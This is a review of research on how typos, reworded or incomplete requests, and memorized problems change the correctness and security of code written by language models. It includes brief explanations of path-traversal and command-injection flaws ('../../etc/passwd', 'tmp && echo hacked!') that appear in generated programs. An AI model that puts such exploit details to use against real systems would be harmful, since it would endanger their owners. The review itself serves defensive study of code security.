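Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, instead searched for the smallest rewording that makes a model fail. They used 900 Java tasks, 600 from textbooks and 300 from real programming work. They report that replacing two or three words in a description is enough, on average, to make a model write an incorrect program instead of a correct one.

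Their method starts from a distance between two texts. Write ‖x, t‖ for the distance between an edited description x and the original t. For a model M, they define two quantities for each task:

failure distance = the smallest ‖x, t‖ at which M fails

safe distance = the largest ‖x, t‖ at which M succeeds on x and on every closer version

If a model succeeds on versions at distances 1 and 2 and fails on the next one, at distance 4, the safe distance is 2 and the failure distance is 4. With images, which can change by tiny amounts, the two distances would be the same. Text changes a word or a character at a time, so there can be a gap between them. The model's robustness is its average safe distance and average failure distance over all tasks.

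To estimate these distances, the researchers looked up the five nearest neighbors of each word in GloVe, a collection of word representations built from how often words appear together. They made an average of 236 edited versions per task by replacing up to five words. They sent these versions to the model, from nearest to farthest, until its program behaved differently from the one it had written for the original description. To compare the two programs, they used software to generate test inputs from both and ran each program on all the inputs.

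The researchers repeated the search with ten ways of measuring distance. Averaged over the ten, the first failure came after 2.0 to 2.3 replaced words, depending on the model. One measure counts the words that differ, so the search tries all the one-word edits first. With that measure, the first failure came after 1.1 to 1.4 replaced words, which means a single replacement was usually enough if the researchers tried enough of them.

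Changing two or three words of a request can break the resulting program, but most small edits may still be harmless. A search took about 14 or 15 requests on average and stopped at the first one that produced a program that behaved differently, so about 93% of the requests near the original did not cause a failure.

Some of the failures may also be unrelated to wording. The procedure generates the original program once and never reruns the unchanged description. A model whose programs differed in behavior 7% of the time from sampling noise alone would produce searches of about the same length. Comparing behavior on generated inputs is also stricter than running ordinary hidden tests, because two programs may differ only in cases that the description leaves open.

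The replacement words come from GloVe, which places words close together when they appear in similar contexts, so they need not be synonyms. Its neighbors for "character" include "protagonist", and those for "with" include "and". One edited request reads "Notes a Java program to replace same depending character with another character". Paul and colleagues kept ungrammatical versions on purpose because users also choose wrong words. But few users would write that sentence, and many of the edits do not keep the original meaning. Paul and colleagues did not repair these edits, although *NLPerturbator* had to repair most of its automatic synonyms on HumanEval.

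All four models failed after smaller edits when the correct solution was more complex, measured by the number of independent paths through the code. They were also less consistent on multi-threading (running several parts of a program at once), regular expressions and data structures than on simple work with arrays and strings. This fits the earlier evidence that small changes matter most when a task is near the limit of a model's ability.

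Paul and colleagues revised the paper in November 2026, but the models they tested are old (Codex, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama2-13B and Falcon 7B), so the exact distances are a poor guide to what a current model would do. Gemini Pro 1.0 was the steadiest by most measures, but many of the differences between models were not statistically significant.

### Model size

Chen and colleagues suggest that StarCoder may have lost less than most of their other models because of its size. Their results give this limited support, because WizardCoder has less than half as many parameters and had the same relative drop on HumanEval, about 1.8%. WizardCoder's training on instructions may have compensated for its smaller size, but the experiment included too few models to separate the effects of size and training. It also provides little evidence about the far larger models that developers now use.

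### Formulas whose meaning provably stays the same

Someone has to judge whether two English requests mean the same thing, but algebra can prove that two formulas are equal. For example, x² − 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1) for every x. If a model writes a correct program when asked for a function that computes one expression and an incorrect program when asked for the other, a change in meaning can't explain the difference.

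Computers round decimal numbers, so two mathematically equal formulas can produce results that differ in the last few digits. A fair test has to allow for these small differences, but it doesn't have to rely on two annotators agreeing about a sentence.

Sarker, Downing and colleagues (2026) examine failures of this kind in *Assessing, Exploiting, and Mitigating Syntactic Robustness Failures in LLM-Based Code Generation*. To mitigate these failures, they simplify the formula in the request before the model receives it.

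Failures on equivalent formulas are clear evidence that form alone can affect the code, because uncertainty about meaning can't explain them. But rewriting a formula may give the model harder algebra to do, whereas replacing "find" with "locate" adds almost no work. These failures therefore don't show that ordinary paraphrases cause failures at a similar rate.

If the simplifier turned all equivalent formulas into the same text, the model would receive identical requests, and only sampling noise could make its programs differ. A spelling checker can correct "Writr" to "Write", but no program can reliably reduce all paraphrases of an English sentence to one standard form.

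### Better wording or better training

Chen and colleagues recommend that developers check their spelling and write instructions instead of questions. Checking spelling takes almost no effort and fits the results, since keyboard slips lowered the average pass rate by 1.4 to 1.7 points. The advice about questions is based mostly on models without much instruction training, so it may already be out of date.

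The alternative is to change the model. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned existing models (trained them further) on programming tasks with deliberately altered descriptions. The models became more robust, but their pass rate was usually about 1 to 3% lower than after fine-tuning on unaltered descriptions, though in a few cases it was higher.

That drop is about as large as the average drop that realistic edits caused in *NLPerturbator*. For someone who mostly writes clean requests, the extra training could therefore lower the average pass rate as much as it raises it. The training makes more sense for a product whose users make many typing errors, or where an occasional failure after a harmless edit is much worse than a slightly lower average.

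## One changed character and a missing security check

The experiments so far measured whether a program gives the right answers. A program can do that and still be unsafe, because ordinary tests rarely include input from an attacker. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) tested whether tiny edits to a request affect the security of the code. They found that one wrong character in the request can lead a model to write a vulnerable program instead of a secure one, although most of their edits made no difference.

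Their tasks come from *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 119 small programming problems. Each problem involves something an attacker could exploit, such as opening a file whose name comes from a user, but the description never mentions security. One set of tests checks that the program does its job, and another checks how it handles hostile input. Earlier security benchmarks mostly scanned the code for known bad patterns without checking that it worked, so a program that did nothing could count as secure.

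Sternfeld and colleagues tested three open models on 108 of these tasks, in five programming languages. The table shows how the models did on the unedited requests. The first number in each cell is the percentage of programs that worked, and the second is the percentage that both worked and passed the security test.

| Model | C | C++ | Go | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama (70B) | 15 / 10 | 41 / 19 | 40 / 14 | 49 / 26 | 76 / 40 |
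| DeepSeek-Coder (33B) | 50 / 22 | 54 / 22 | 37 / 16 | 65 / 39 | 83 / 39 |
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 62 / 33 | 71 / 52 | 63 / 39 | 61 / 44 | 88 / 56 |

The researchers then made 18 edits at each token position. Six changed one character to a random letter, six changed three characters, and six replaced the whole token with one that the model represents similarly. A Python request averages 118 tokens for DeepSeek-Coder, so each task had about 2,100 edited versions. The models wrote one program for each version at temperature zero.

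### An archive that writes outside its folder

One Python task is to write a function that unpacks a tar archive, a single file that bundles many others, into a given folder. The function should return True if this succeeds; "otherwise, if any error occurs", it should return False. Given the original request, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a program that works out where each file would end up and stops if any would land outside the folder.

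One edit replaced the comma with a V, so the request read "otherwiseV if any error occurs". The new program checks that the archive and the folder exist, then unpacks everything without checking where the files will go.

That check matters because every file in an archive comes with a path, and two dots in a path mean "the folder above". If the program unpacks into /srv/uploads without the check, a file named ../../etc/passwd ends up at /etc/passwd, where Linux keeps its list of user accounts. This weakness, known as path traversal, lets anyone who can send the program an archive overwrite files anywhere the program has permission to write, possibly including code that the computer will run later. A developer who tried both programs on a normal archive would see no difference.

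Even the first program isn't fully safe. It compares paths character by character, so if the folder is /srv/uploads, it would also accept a file to be written to /srv/uploads-old. "Secure" here means only that a program withstood the benchmark's attack.

In a second example, the C++ task is to list the contents of a "user-provided directory path". Qwen3-Coder originally passed the path to the listing command as a separate argument, so the system could only treat it as a path. When an edit changed "path" to "LotY", the model pasted the user's text into a command line. A user who enters "tmp && echo hacked!" can then run their own command. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the edit removed the cue that the path is untrusted. This is doubtful because the words "user-provided" are still there, and the full original phrase appears again later in the request.

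### How many edits mattered, and where

Sternfeld and colleagues counted a weakness as affected if at least ten edits to its task changed the result. By this measure, edits affected a large share of the weaknesses in the benchmark. But ten is a low threshold for a task with about 2,000 edited versions, because the weakness can count as affected even if 99.5% of the edits leave the result unchanged.

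In Python, edits affected many tasks, but only a small share of the edits to each task made a difference. When the researchers raised the threshold for counting a task as affected from ten edits to 50, Python became the least affected language. In Go, edits affected few tasks, but a high share of the edits to each affected task made a difference. The Go result rests on very few programs, though, because CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder each solved only about three of the 19 Go tasks securely before any edits, so few tasks could become insecure.

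Edits did more harm than good overall, especially for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, and affected Qwen3-Coder least. The comparison is fair to models with different starting scores because it measures harm only on tasks the model had passed and improvement only on tasks it had failed. Edits changed a program's function more often than they changed only its security.

The harm from an edit rose through the first third of the request, peaked in the middle and fell toward the end. At most of the sensitive positions, only a few of the 18 edits changed the result, so the exact replacement mattered. At a few positions, often parameter names or values in worked examples, nearly all of the edits changed it.

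Some edits made the code safer. One Python task is to build a web address from a user ID, with "aBc123" as the example ID. Qwen3-Coder's original program didn't check that the ID contained only letters and digits, which could let an attacker redirect the request. The model added the check after most of the edits to "user ID" or to either copy of the example value. In a similar task in C, edits to the example values led the model to drop a check.

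Editing an example, however, can change more than the wording. If the example's input is "aBc123" and its output contains "aBx123", the request contradicts itself, and a careful programmer might also respond differently. The "otherwiseV" edit is better evidence of fragility because it leaves the meaning clear.

Other studies disagree about which part of a request matters most for security. In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) deleted one phrase at a time and scanned the resulting code automatically. Most deletions made little difference. In Java, deletions from the opening sentence were riskiest, while in Python the risk seemed to rise with each later sentence, approaching 100% at the end of the longest requests. But the study compared these results with the average over all edited requests, and only long requests have a sixth or seventh sentence, so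 the rise could come from the tasks that have long descriptions.

Consistent rewording may also change individual programs without changing the overall pattern. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that code became less secure as requests became less well formed, and found the same trend in repeat tests with two sets of equivalent rewordings.

### Was it noise?

Unlike the Copilot experiment, this one included reruns. Sternfeld and colleagues generated three programs from each original request, and the test results differed in only 2 of 324 cases. Sampling noise therefore explains very little of the main result, although they didn't report reruns of the edited requests.

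To check that the result did not depend on using temperature zero, the researchers repeated the experiment at a temperature of 0.8, with ten programs for every version of a request. They counted an edit only if the difference in passes was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of comparisons. The edits affected a similar number of weaknesses as at temperature zero. Ten programs per version can reveal only large shifts, so the edits that passed this test had more than a marginal effect.

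At ordinary temperatures, though, the security of the code can vary even when the request is spelled perfectly. In the CWEval paper, GPT-4o wrote a working and secure program in 50% of single attempts at a temperature of 0.8. Given 50 attempts per task, it wrote at least one such program for 71% of tasks. So for at least a fifth of the tasks, identical requests produced both acceptable and unacceptable programs.

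The researchers also tested gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI with 120 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Coder, with only 3 billion. The overall pattern was the same, but gpt-oss tended to be more fragile than Qwen2.5-Coder. Edits rarely changed only the security of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs, partly because fewer of them were secure in the first place. The two models differ in much more than size, including who developed them, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

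### How a wrong letter reaches the model

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. Software first splits the text into tokens from a fixed list, in which most common words have their own token. A misspelled word usually isn't on the list, so the software splits it into fragments that are. For example, "young" is a single token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg" (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*).

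The fragments can have misleading meanings of their own. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) describes how BERT, an earlier language model, receives the misspelling "natuee" as "nat", "ue" and "e", whose combined representations are nothing like that of "nature". The damage from a typing error depends partly on the model's list of tokens. According to *TokSuite* (2025), typing errors tend to harm models whose lists contain many whole words more than models that use smaller pieces, because an error leaves most of the smaller pieces unchanged.

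Models can often recover a mistyped word from its context. Tsuji and colleagues asked models to name the word that matched a dictionary definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They kept only the definitions that each model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word of each definition. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the version of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and to 95% for the version with 27 billion.

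To find the parts of the model involved in this recovery, the researchers compared misspelled words with correctly spelled words split into unusual pieces, such as "y" and "oung". This separated the effect of the misspelling from that of the split. They then switched off the 0.5% of neurons (small units in the network) that responded most specifically to misspellings. This lowered the smaller model's accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. Accuracy on correctly spelled definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons do more than handle misspellings.

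These were word puzzles rather than programming tasks, but they suggest how "otherwiseV" could remove a security check. If the repair is incomplete, the model represents the edited request slightly differently from the original. When the model is almost equally likely to write the program with or without the check, that small difference could lead it to leave the check out. Sternfeld and colleagues did not trace this edit through the model, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

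### Predicting the vulnerability before the code exists

At each layer, a model represents the text it has processed as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. Sternfeld and colleagues tested whether the hidden state at the end of the request, before the model writes any code, can be used to predict whether the program will work and be secure. They trained a separate small classifier, called a probe, for each combination of model, language and task, using only tasks where at least 10% of the edits changed the result.

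The probes' average AUC (area under the curve) was about 0.70 for each model. AUC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen edited request that led to a working, secure program than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

On average, the probes did better on weaknesses in input handling, where the program has to check or clean data from outside, than on weaknesses in secure defaults, where safety depends on choosing a good setting such as a strong encryption method. The mean AUC was 0.753 for input handling and 0.674 for secure defaults. Within input handling, the AUC was 0.83 for command injection and 0.749 for the archive task.

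Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a check on input changes the structure of the whole function, so whether the model includes one is determined early. A setting is often a single word, which may depend only on the token probabilities when the model writes it. Two exceptions fit this account. Weak AES encryption, which takes several statements to fix, had the highest AUC in the secure-defaults group (0.761). XPath injection, which takes only a local change to a query, had the lowest AUC in the input-handling group (0.640).

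The difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the p-value is probably too low because the researchers assigned the weaknesses to groups by hand and describe the groups as clusters they saw in the results. Each probe's training and test data also came from edits to the same request, so a probe could do well by recognizing which part of the request was damaged, without detecting anything about security in general. A useful warning system would have to work on new tasks, and even an AUC of 0.753 means the probe ranks about one pair in four in the wrong order.

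### Editing the layer that reacts to the error

Hidden states can also guide a repair. *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CREME, a method that changes a small part of a model to make it less sensitive to one kind of edit. It needs only one pair of requests, an original and a perturbed version. In the paper's example, CodeLlama correctly computes 2ⁿ modulo p from the original request but computes 2 × n modulo p when the request contains "mmodulo" and "numerixs".

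CREME first looks for the layer where the error does the most damage. It runs the model on the perturbed request, replaces the hidden states at one layer with those from the original request, and lets the later layers finish the program. It repeats this for every layer and calculates

restoration = (pass rate after replacement − perturbed pass rate) / (original pass rate − perturbed pass rate)

CREME edits the layer with the highest restoration. It adjusts one block of that layer's parameters, in at most 20 small steps, to bring the hidden states for the two requests closer together. A penalty discourages changes to the hidden states for the original request.

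The researchers tested the edited versions of CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, each with 7 billion parameters, on other requests with the same kind of error. The pass rate on perturbed requests rose by an average of 63% in relative terms. Averaged over the eight main comparisons, it rose from 23% to 37%, while the unedited models scored 69% on the same requests without errors. CREME closed roughly a third of that gap. It changed pass rates on the full benchmarks with clean requests by less than one percentage point.

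The test set contained only requests where the perturbation had already lowered the pass rate by at least 30 points. That makes the gains look larger than they would be for ordinary requests, where typing errors lowered the pass rate by about one point on average in *NLPerturbator*. Some of the improvement could also be chance, since requests chosen for their low scores tend to score better when tested again.

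Finding the right layer helped, but editing a randomly chosen middle layer still restored about four fifths as much. The method worked less well for rephrased sentences than for most small slips, and it requires access to the model's parameters. The researchers did not test security, so it is unknown whether CREME would have kept the check in the archive program.

### Real typing errors and newer models

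Many of the edits are not very realistic as typos, although Sternfeld and colleagues describe them as the kind that inattention produces. They replace a character anywhere in the request with a random letter, sometimes a capital. People more often hit a neighboring key or swap two letters, and they may notice a capital V in place of a comma. The experiment shows that harmful single-character edits exist, but it doesn't measure how often a developer's own typos would cause a vulnerability.

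The models are also well behind those of late 2026. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, ran 32 models on the unedited CWEval requests. In every family of models, the newest flagship wrote more secure code than the first one tested, but it still wrote some programs that worked but failed the security test. These made up 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs and 28% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The researchers did not test typing errors, so it is unclear whether newer models are less affected by them.

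A developer can get the dangerous version of the archive program even from a request without typos, so spelling may not be the main problem for path traversal. For all but two of the newest models, at least half of the working programs for these tasks were insecure, and the Python programs unpacked archives without filtering the files.

Asking for secure code helps only a little, if at all. When Peng and colleagues added an instruction to write secure code without vulnerabilities, the share of programs that worked and were secure rose from 43% to 47% for Claude 3.5 Haiku but fell from 40% to 37% for Llama 3.1 70B. The code already in the request may matter more. Santos de Moura and colleagues inspected one Python task in which the request imported an unsafe tool for reading data files. About four in five programs used that tool. The rest used a safe alternative, and all of these programs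 were secure.

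## Deleted words and reversed conditions

The experiments so far tested whether programs change when they should stay the same. A model can also make the opposite mistake, writing the same program when the request calls for a different one. *Codex Hacks HackerRank* (Karmakar, Prenner and colleagues, 2022) reports an example from Codex, the model behind early versions of Copilot. Codex solved an exercise from the programming site HackerRank that asks for the sum of the elements in a set. When the researchers changed "sum" to "product", Codex still wrote the program for the sum. For the set {2, 3, 4}, that program prints 9 instead of 24.

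Experiments like this need new tests. The old tests expect 9, so they would pass the wrong program and fail the right one.

### Fifty LeetCode problems with edited descriptions

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, looked for the same failure in newer models. They took 50 LeetCode problems, removed the worked examples and the limits on the input, and edited each description in up to ten cumulative steps. They made three kinds of edit:

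- Progressive deletion removes 10% of the tokens at each step.
- A lexical flip replaces one word to change the task, such as "max" with "min".
- Jargon inflation replaces an ordinary word with an obscure technical one.

Six models wrote 11,853 programs, and the researchers ran each one on the tests for the original problem. Because a descriptive function name can reveal the task, they also ran versions in which the function was called "solved". The table shows how often programs still passed the original tests.

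| Edit | Original function name | Neutral name |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive deletion | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon inflation | 56% | 46% |
| Lexical flip | 46% | 34% |

Ismailov and Asanova conclude that models still pass in 85% of cases when 90% of the request is deleted, and that only 54% of programs react to a flipped word. Both figures come from three of the models: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. To save money, they tested the three reasoning models only with neutral names and did not test them on deletions.

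The 85% is close to the models' success rate with the full descriptions, which was about 85 to 92%. The paper is less clear about how much text was removed. It describes removing 10% of the remaining tokens ten times, which would leave about 35% of the text, but its results also mention requests that had lost at least 80% of their words.

Passing after a deletion isn't necessarily a fault. A developer who received half a description and a function called countSegments would probably write the function that the name suggests. Asking about the missing details would be better, but the prompt required a program in a fixed format, which discouraged questions. The 65% with a neutral name is more surprising, although the parameters and other starter code still contained clues.

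The 54% is not a reliable measure of how often models respond to a changed condition. It counts every program that failed the old tests, including those that were simply wrong. It also covers whole series of flips, and by the tenth step fewer than 30% of most models' programs still passed. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 choose the flips, telling it to change one word "in a subtle and non-obvious way", and wrote no new tests. They acknowledge that some of the edited problems may have kept their original answers.

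Reversing a condition can also make a request contradict itself if the function's name stays the same. For example, if the description asks for a minimum but the function is still called findMaximum, it isn't obvious which to follow.

The jargon results are even harder to interpret. In the paper's worked example, the task is to count the unbroken runs of "non-space characters" in a string. The edits replaced "characters" with "glyphs", "phonemes" and other terms, but all the models kept splitting the string at its spaces. Ismailov and Asanova count this as a failure to adapt, but the old program is arguably still correct, because renaming the characters doesn't change the number of runs between spaces.

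Extended reasoning made little difference to how models handled flipped words. After jargon edits, the reasoning models passed the original tests 4 percentage points more often than the other models. This is a fault only if the edits changed the task.

### Do models recall the problem?

Ismailov and Asanova suggest that models recognize a familiar problem, often from the function's name, and default to its standard solution. A test by Karmakar and colleagues provides direct evidence that Codex did this. They chose 88 HackerRank problems whose first sentence doesn't specify what the program should do, and gave Codex only that sentence. Codex wrote a complete and correct solution for 33 of them. One of these sentences states only that Dr. John Wesley has a spreadsheet of student IDs, marks, classes and names. Codex wrote a program to calculate the average mark, which is the task described in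 the rest of the problem.

Codex also solved only 3 of 20 HackerRank problems with a changed goal, often writing the program for the original problem instead. But memorization doesn't explain every failure. Codex solved a HumanEval problem about the logical operation XOR but failed when the researchers replaced XOR with NAND, even though OpenAI had kept HumanEval out of Codex's training data.

*Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-controlled test. GPT-5 changed one piece of logic in the reference solution to each task and rewrote the description to match. The researchers gave every changed task its own tests, and four programmers reviewed every pair of original and changed tasks. One original task is to convert a number to binary, so 8 becomes 1000. The changed version asks for the bits in reverse order, so 8 becomes 0001.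 Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved the original but failed the changed version.

GPT-5 also paraphrased the original descriptions without changing the task, which separates the effect of new wording from the effect of a new meaning. The table gives pass rates for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models with usable results on each benchmark. MBPP+ contains easy tasks, and BigCodeBench contains harder ones that use many software libraries.

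| Benchmark and model size | Original | Paraphrased | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, 0.5 billion parameters | 40.2% | 41.8% | 29.4% |
| MBPP+, 32 billion | 75.1% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| BigCodeBench, 1.5 billion | 22.8% | 23.6% | 9.6% |
| BigCodeBench, 32 billion | 44.0% | 40.7% | 27.0% |

The largest model adapted well on easy tasks. Even the model with 14 billion parameters handled reversed conditions well, such as "min" for "max". It solved 72% of the original MBPP+ tasks of this kind and 81% of the reversed ones. On tasks with changed limits and rules, its pass rate fell from 64% to 49%.

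This pattern fits poorly with the recall explanation. MBPP is older and more widely known than BigCodeBench, and larger models generally memorize more, so large models should have had the most trouble with changed MBPP tasks, but they had the least. The size of the drop on BigCodeBench is also uncertain, because the researchers had to write new tests for its changed tasks. The paraphrased tasks used the old tests, so their results would not reveal a problem with the new ones.

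Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on some BigCodeBench solutions and tested it on changed versions of other tasks. Afterward, its programs for those tasks were more similar to the original solutions (0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.19), and the relative drop grew from 37% to 44%. The training did not include these tasks, so the model had probably picked up general habits instead of individual answers. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the failures come from memorized answers.

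A strong default answer can cause the same failure outside programming. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) negated general questions that models had answered correctly. The models changed their answers in only 28.9 to 62.6% of cases.

Recent models still memorize code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 19.2% of the benchmark's code sections almost word for word. *E2E-SWE* (2026), in which agents build whole codebases, measured the share of 12-token sequences in an agent's code that also appear in the reference code. That share exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks for each of three Claude models, and on no tasks for eight other models. But *BOBA* found that models did not pass measurably more often on repositories they had memorized.

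### What recall means for experiments on rewording

Many experiments on rewording use HumanEval, MBPP or old LeetCode problems. If models recall these problems, the experiments may underestimate the effect of rewording on unfamiliar tasks, as the results in *Code Roulette* suggested. Recall could also lead the experiments to overestimate the effect. If a model needs the exact wording to recognize a problem, a paraphrase removes an advantage that the model would not have had on an unfamiliar task.

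*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) relies on this second effect and measures memorization by how sensitive a model is to small edits. A model that recognized problems from their general idea would score low on this measure.

Zhang and colleagues found that paraphrasing slightly raised the pass rate of all six Qwen2.5 models on MBPP+, but lowered it on BigCodeBench for four of the five models with usable results. That fits the idea that familiarity hides the effect of rewording, though BigCodeBench is also harder.

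The Copilot experiment and *NLPerturbator* both left function names unchanged, but Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) measured the names' effect on HumanEval in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*. Replacing precise words in the description with vaguer ones barely changed Claude Sonnet 4's pass rate, which went from 95.7% to 96.3%. When the researchers also made the function's name vaguer, the pass rate fell to 89.0%. For GPT-5 mini, the vaguer description caused most of the drop.

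A good name is useful information, so this loss doesn't prove that models are recalling memorized code. *When Names Disappear* (2025) provides stronger evidence. It hid the names in existing code and found that models became less accurate at working out what the code does when it runs, even though names don't affect this. The paper suggests that names may serve as "access keys" to memorized material, but they may just make code easier to follow, as they do for people.

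An experiment on rewording can reduce the problem by using tasks published after the models' training data ended. If it has to use older tasks, it should also test neutral function names. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) instead paraphrases and reorders each SWE-bench problem statement to remove familiar phrasing. A second model then checks that no requirement has been lost.

### Incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory descriptions

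In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) tested unclear requests. GPT-4 wrote an incomplete, an ambiguous and a contradictory version of each HumanEval and MBPP task description. Five researchers reviewed these versions, and the team corrected any that seemed unnatural or lacked the intended fault. For example, one original task is to "get the n smallest items from a dataset". The incomplete version asks for "items from a dataset", the ambiguous one asks for "the smallest of a data group", and the contradictory one asks for the n smallest items, "but return one item only".

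Seven models, including GPT-4 and versions of Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5, wrote programs from these descriptions. The table shows the average of their pass rates, with the drop in percentage points in brackets.

| Description | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | 42.1% |
| Incomplete | 45.5% (22.2) | 24.3% (17.8) |
| Ambiguous | 40.4% (27.3) | 25.6% (16.5) |
| Contradictory | 6.6% (61.1) | 17.0% (25.1) |

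Contradictions on HumanEval lowered scores far more than the paper's summary figure of 20 to 40 points. Qwen2.5-32B, the best model on the original descriptions, fell from 86.0% to 8.5%.

All these scores come from the original tests. A program that returns one item obeys the instruction added at the end of the contradictory request, but it fails because the tests expect n items. The drop in scores for contradictory requests therefore includes programs that responded to the added instruction. Ismailov and Asanova would count the same failure as a sign that the model had noticed the edit, so the same test result can have opposite meanings in the two studies.

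Some of the HumanEval edits also removed details that the tests may have depended on. One task is to swap upper and lower case letters. Its ambiguous version leaves out the function's name and the worked example, and asks that letters which "stand tall now crouch". Even a correct program would fail if the tests called the function by its original name and the researchers did not supply that name separately. Larbi and colleagues add that their edits may have made memorized problems harder to recognize.

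The models were also poor at spotting unclear requests. Larbi and colleagues asked them to label 300 original and 300 faulty descriptions as clear or unclear. The best correlation between a model's answers and the correct labels was just under 0.5, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers contrast this with human developers, who would ask for clarification, but they didn't test any developers.

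A developer may get no error message when the code is wrong. On HumanEval, 95% of the programs that GPT-4 wrote from contradictory descriptions ran without an error, but only 6.7% passed the tests.

### When less detail helps

Akli and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on *When Prompts Go Wrong*, found that pass rates fell much less when requests were longer. They tested ten models on HumanEval and on 1,055 longer problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-competition problems. Deleting one constraint lowered the average pass rate by 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval but only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. Vaguer wording lowered it by 7.1 and 0.2 points, respectively.

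Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to repetition. A HumanEval problem is usually a short description with a few examples, while a LiveCodeBench problem has a full explanation, a list of limits, an input format and worked examples, which overlap. One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. Without the words "distinct positive", there is no smallest sum, because negative numbers can be as low as you like. But the request still gives the answer for n = 5 and k = 4 as 18, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6. A careful reader could work out the missing words from that. (A coding agent may also be able to find a missing detail elsewhere in the repository.)

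On LiveCodeBench, deleting a constraint broke about 39 correct solutions per model and fixed about 29 incorrect ones, so the small average loss again understated how many individual programs changed.

In one case that improved, the task is to find the length of the shortest journey that visits every city in a road network without loops. Returning to the start would mean covering every road twice, a total of 18 units in the example. The traveler doesn't have to return, which saves the length of the longest route between any two cities (7 units), so the answer is 11. With the original wording, the model subtracted the length of the longest single road (4 units) and got 14. When the researchers deleted the line saying that road lengths go up to 10⁹, the model used the right method and passed.

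Akli and colleagues think that the deleted line, together with a note about very large numbers, had led the model to an unsuitable shortcut. That is plausible, but an arbitrary edit might have had the same effect, and each model wrote only one program per request.

The paper cites problems that improved for at least two models as evidence of a systematic cause. There were 69 of these with vaguer wording and 27 with a deleted constraint. If each model's improvements had been spread randomly across the 1,055 problems, about 58 and 31 problems, respectively, would have improved for at least two models. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that particular words were misleading the models.

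The results of *When Prompts Go Wrong* and this experiment can both be correct, because missing information does more harm when nothing else in the request supplies it. The averages also depend on the difficulty of the benchmarks. Before any edits, the ten models solved an average of 73% of HumanEval problems but only 24% of LiveCodeBench problems, so on LiveCodeBench they had fewer correct solutions to lose and many more failures that an edit might fix.

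The results on the two benchmarks are much closer when only the problems that a model had already solved are counted. Deleting a constraint broke about 20% of these solutions on HumanEval and 15% on LiveCodeBench, while vaguer wording broke 16% and 17%. A developer whose original request would have worked therefore runs a similar risk with either kind of problem. GPT-5 mini, the strongest model on LiveCodeBench, fell more than average when a constraint was missing, from 52.5% to 48.5%.

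Leaving out details sometimes leads to better code, but it isn't a reliable approach because a developer can't tell in advance which detail to remove.

### People who wrote fuller specifications for ChatGPT

If missing details cause failures, getting people to supply them should help. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) tested this with 72 people who had studied how to write software requirements. Each used ChatGPT-4o to write a Python program that either suggested meeting times or checked whether limited resources could cover a set of requests. Everyone with the same task received the same deliberately vague description. For example, the meeting task mentioned "typical working hours" without saying what they were.

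The researchers randomly assigned 24 people to each of three groups. The first group could start prompting immediately, and its programs failed an average of 21.5 of 33 hidden tests. The second group first filled in a short form covering the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints and assumptions, and its programs failed an average of 19.7. The third group filled in a longer form that also covered unusual cases, rules for breaking ties, conditions that must always hold and things the program must never do. Its programs failed an average of 11.4 tests, though only one of the 24 passed them all.

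The differences between the groups were statistically significant in a simple comparison (p < 0.001). A more complex model also estimated that the long form roughly halved failures, but this estimate was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205). Assignment was random, so the simple comparison is fair and the benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The hidden tests may exaggerate the benefit. Some checked "plausible domain rules" that the description never stated, so a program could fail because its author made a different but reasonable choice. The tests also covered many of the same kinds of requirement that the long form asked about, such as tie-breaking and unusual cases.

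The forms also affected how people estimated their program's score. Those who started without a form overestimated it by about 23 percentage points. Those with the long form were more cautious but no more accurate, underestimating it by 22 points.

The experiment can show that people often leave important rules out of their requests and that a detailed form helps them think of more, but it can't separate the effect of the written specification from that of the extra thinking needed to write it. People who included more of what they wrote on the form in their prompts had fewer failures (14.1 against 19.5), but this difference was not significant after adjustment.

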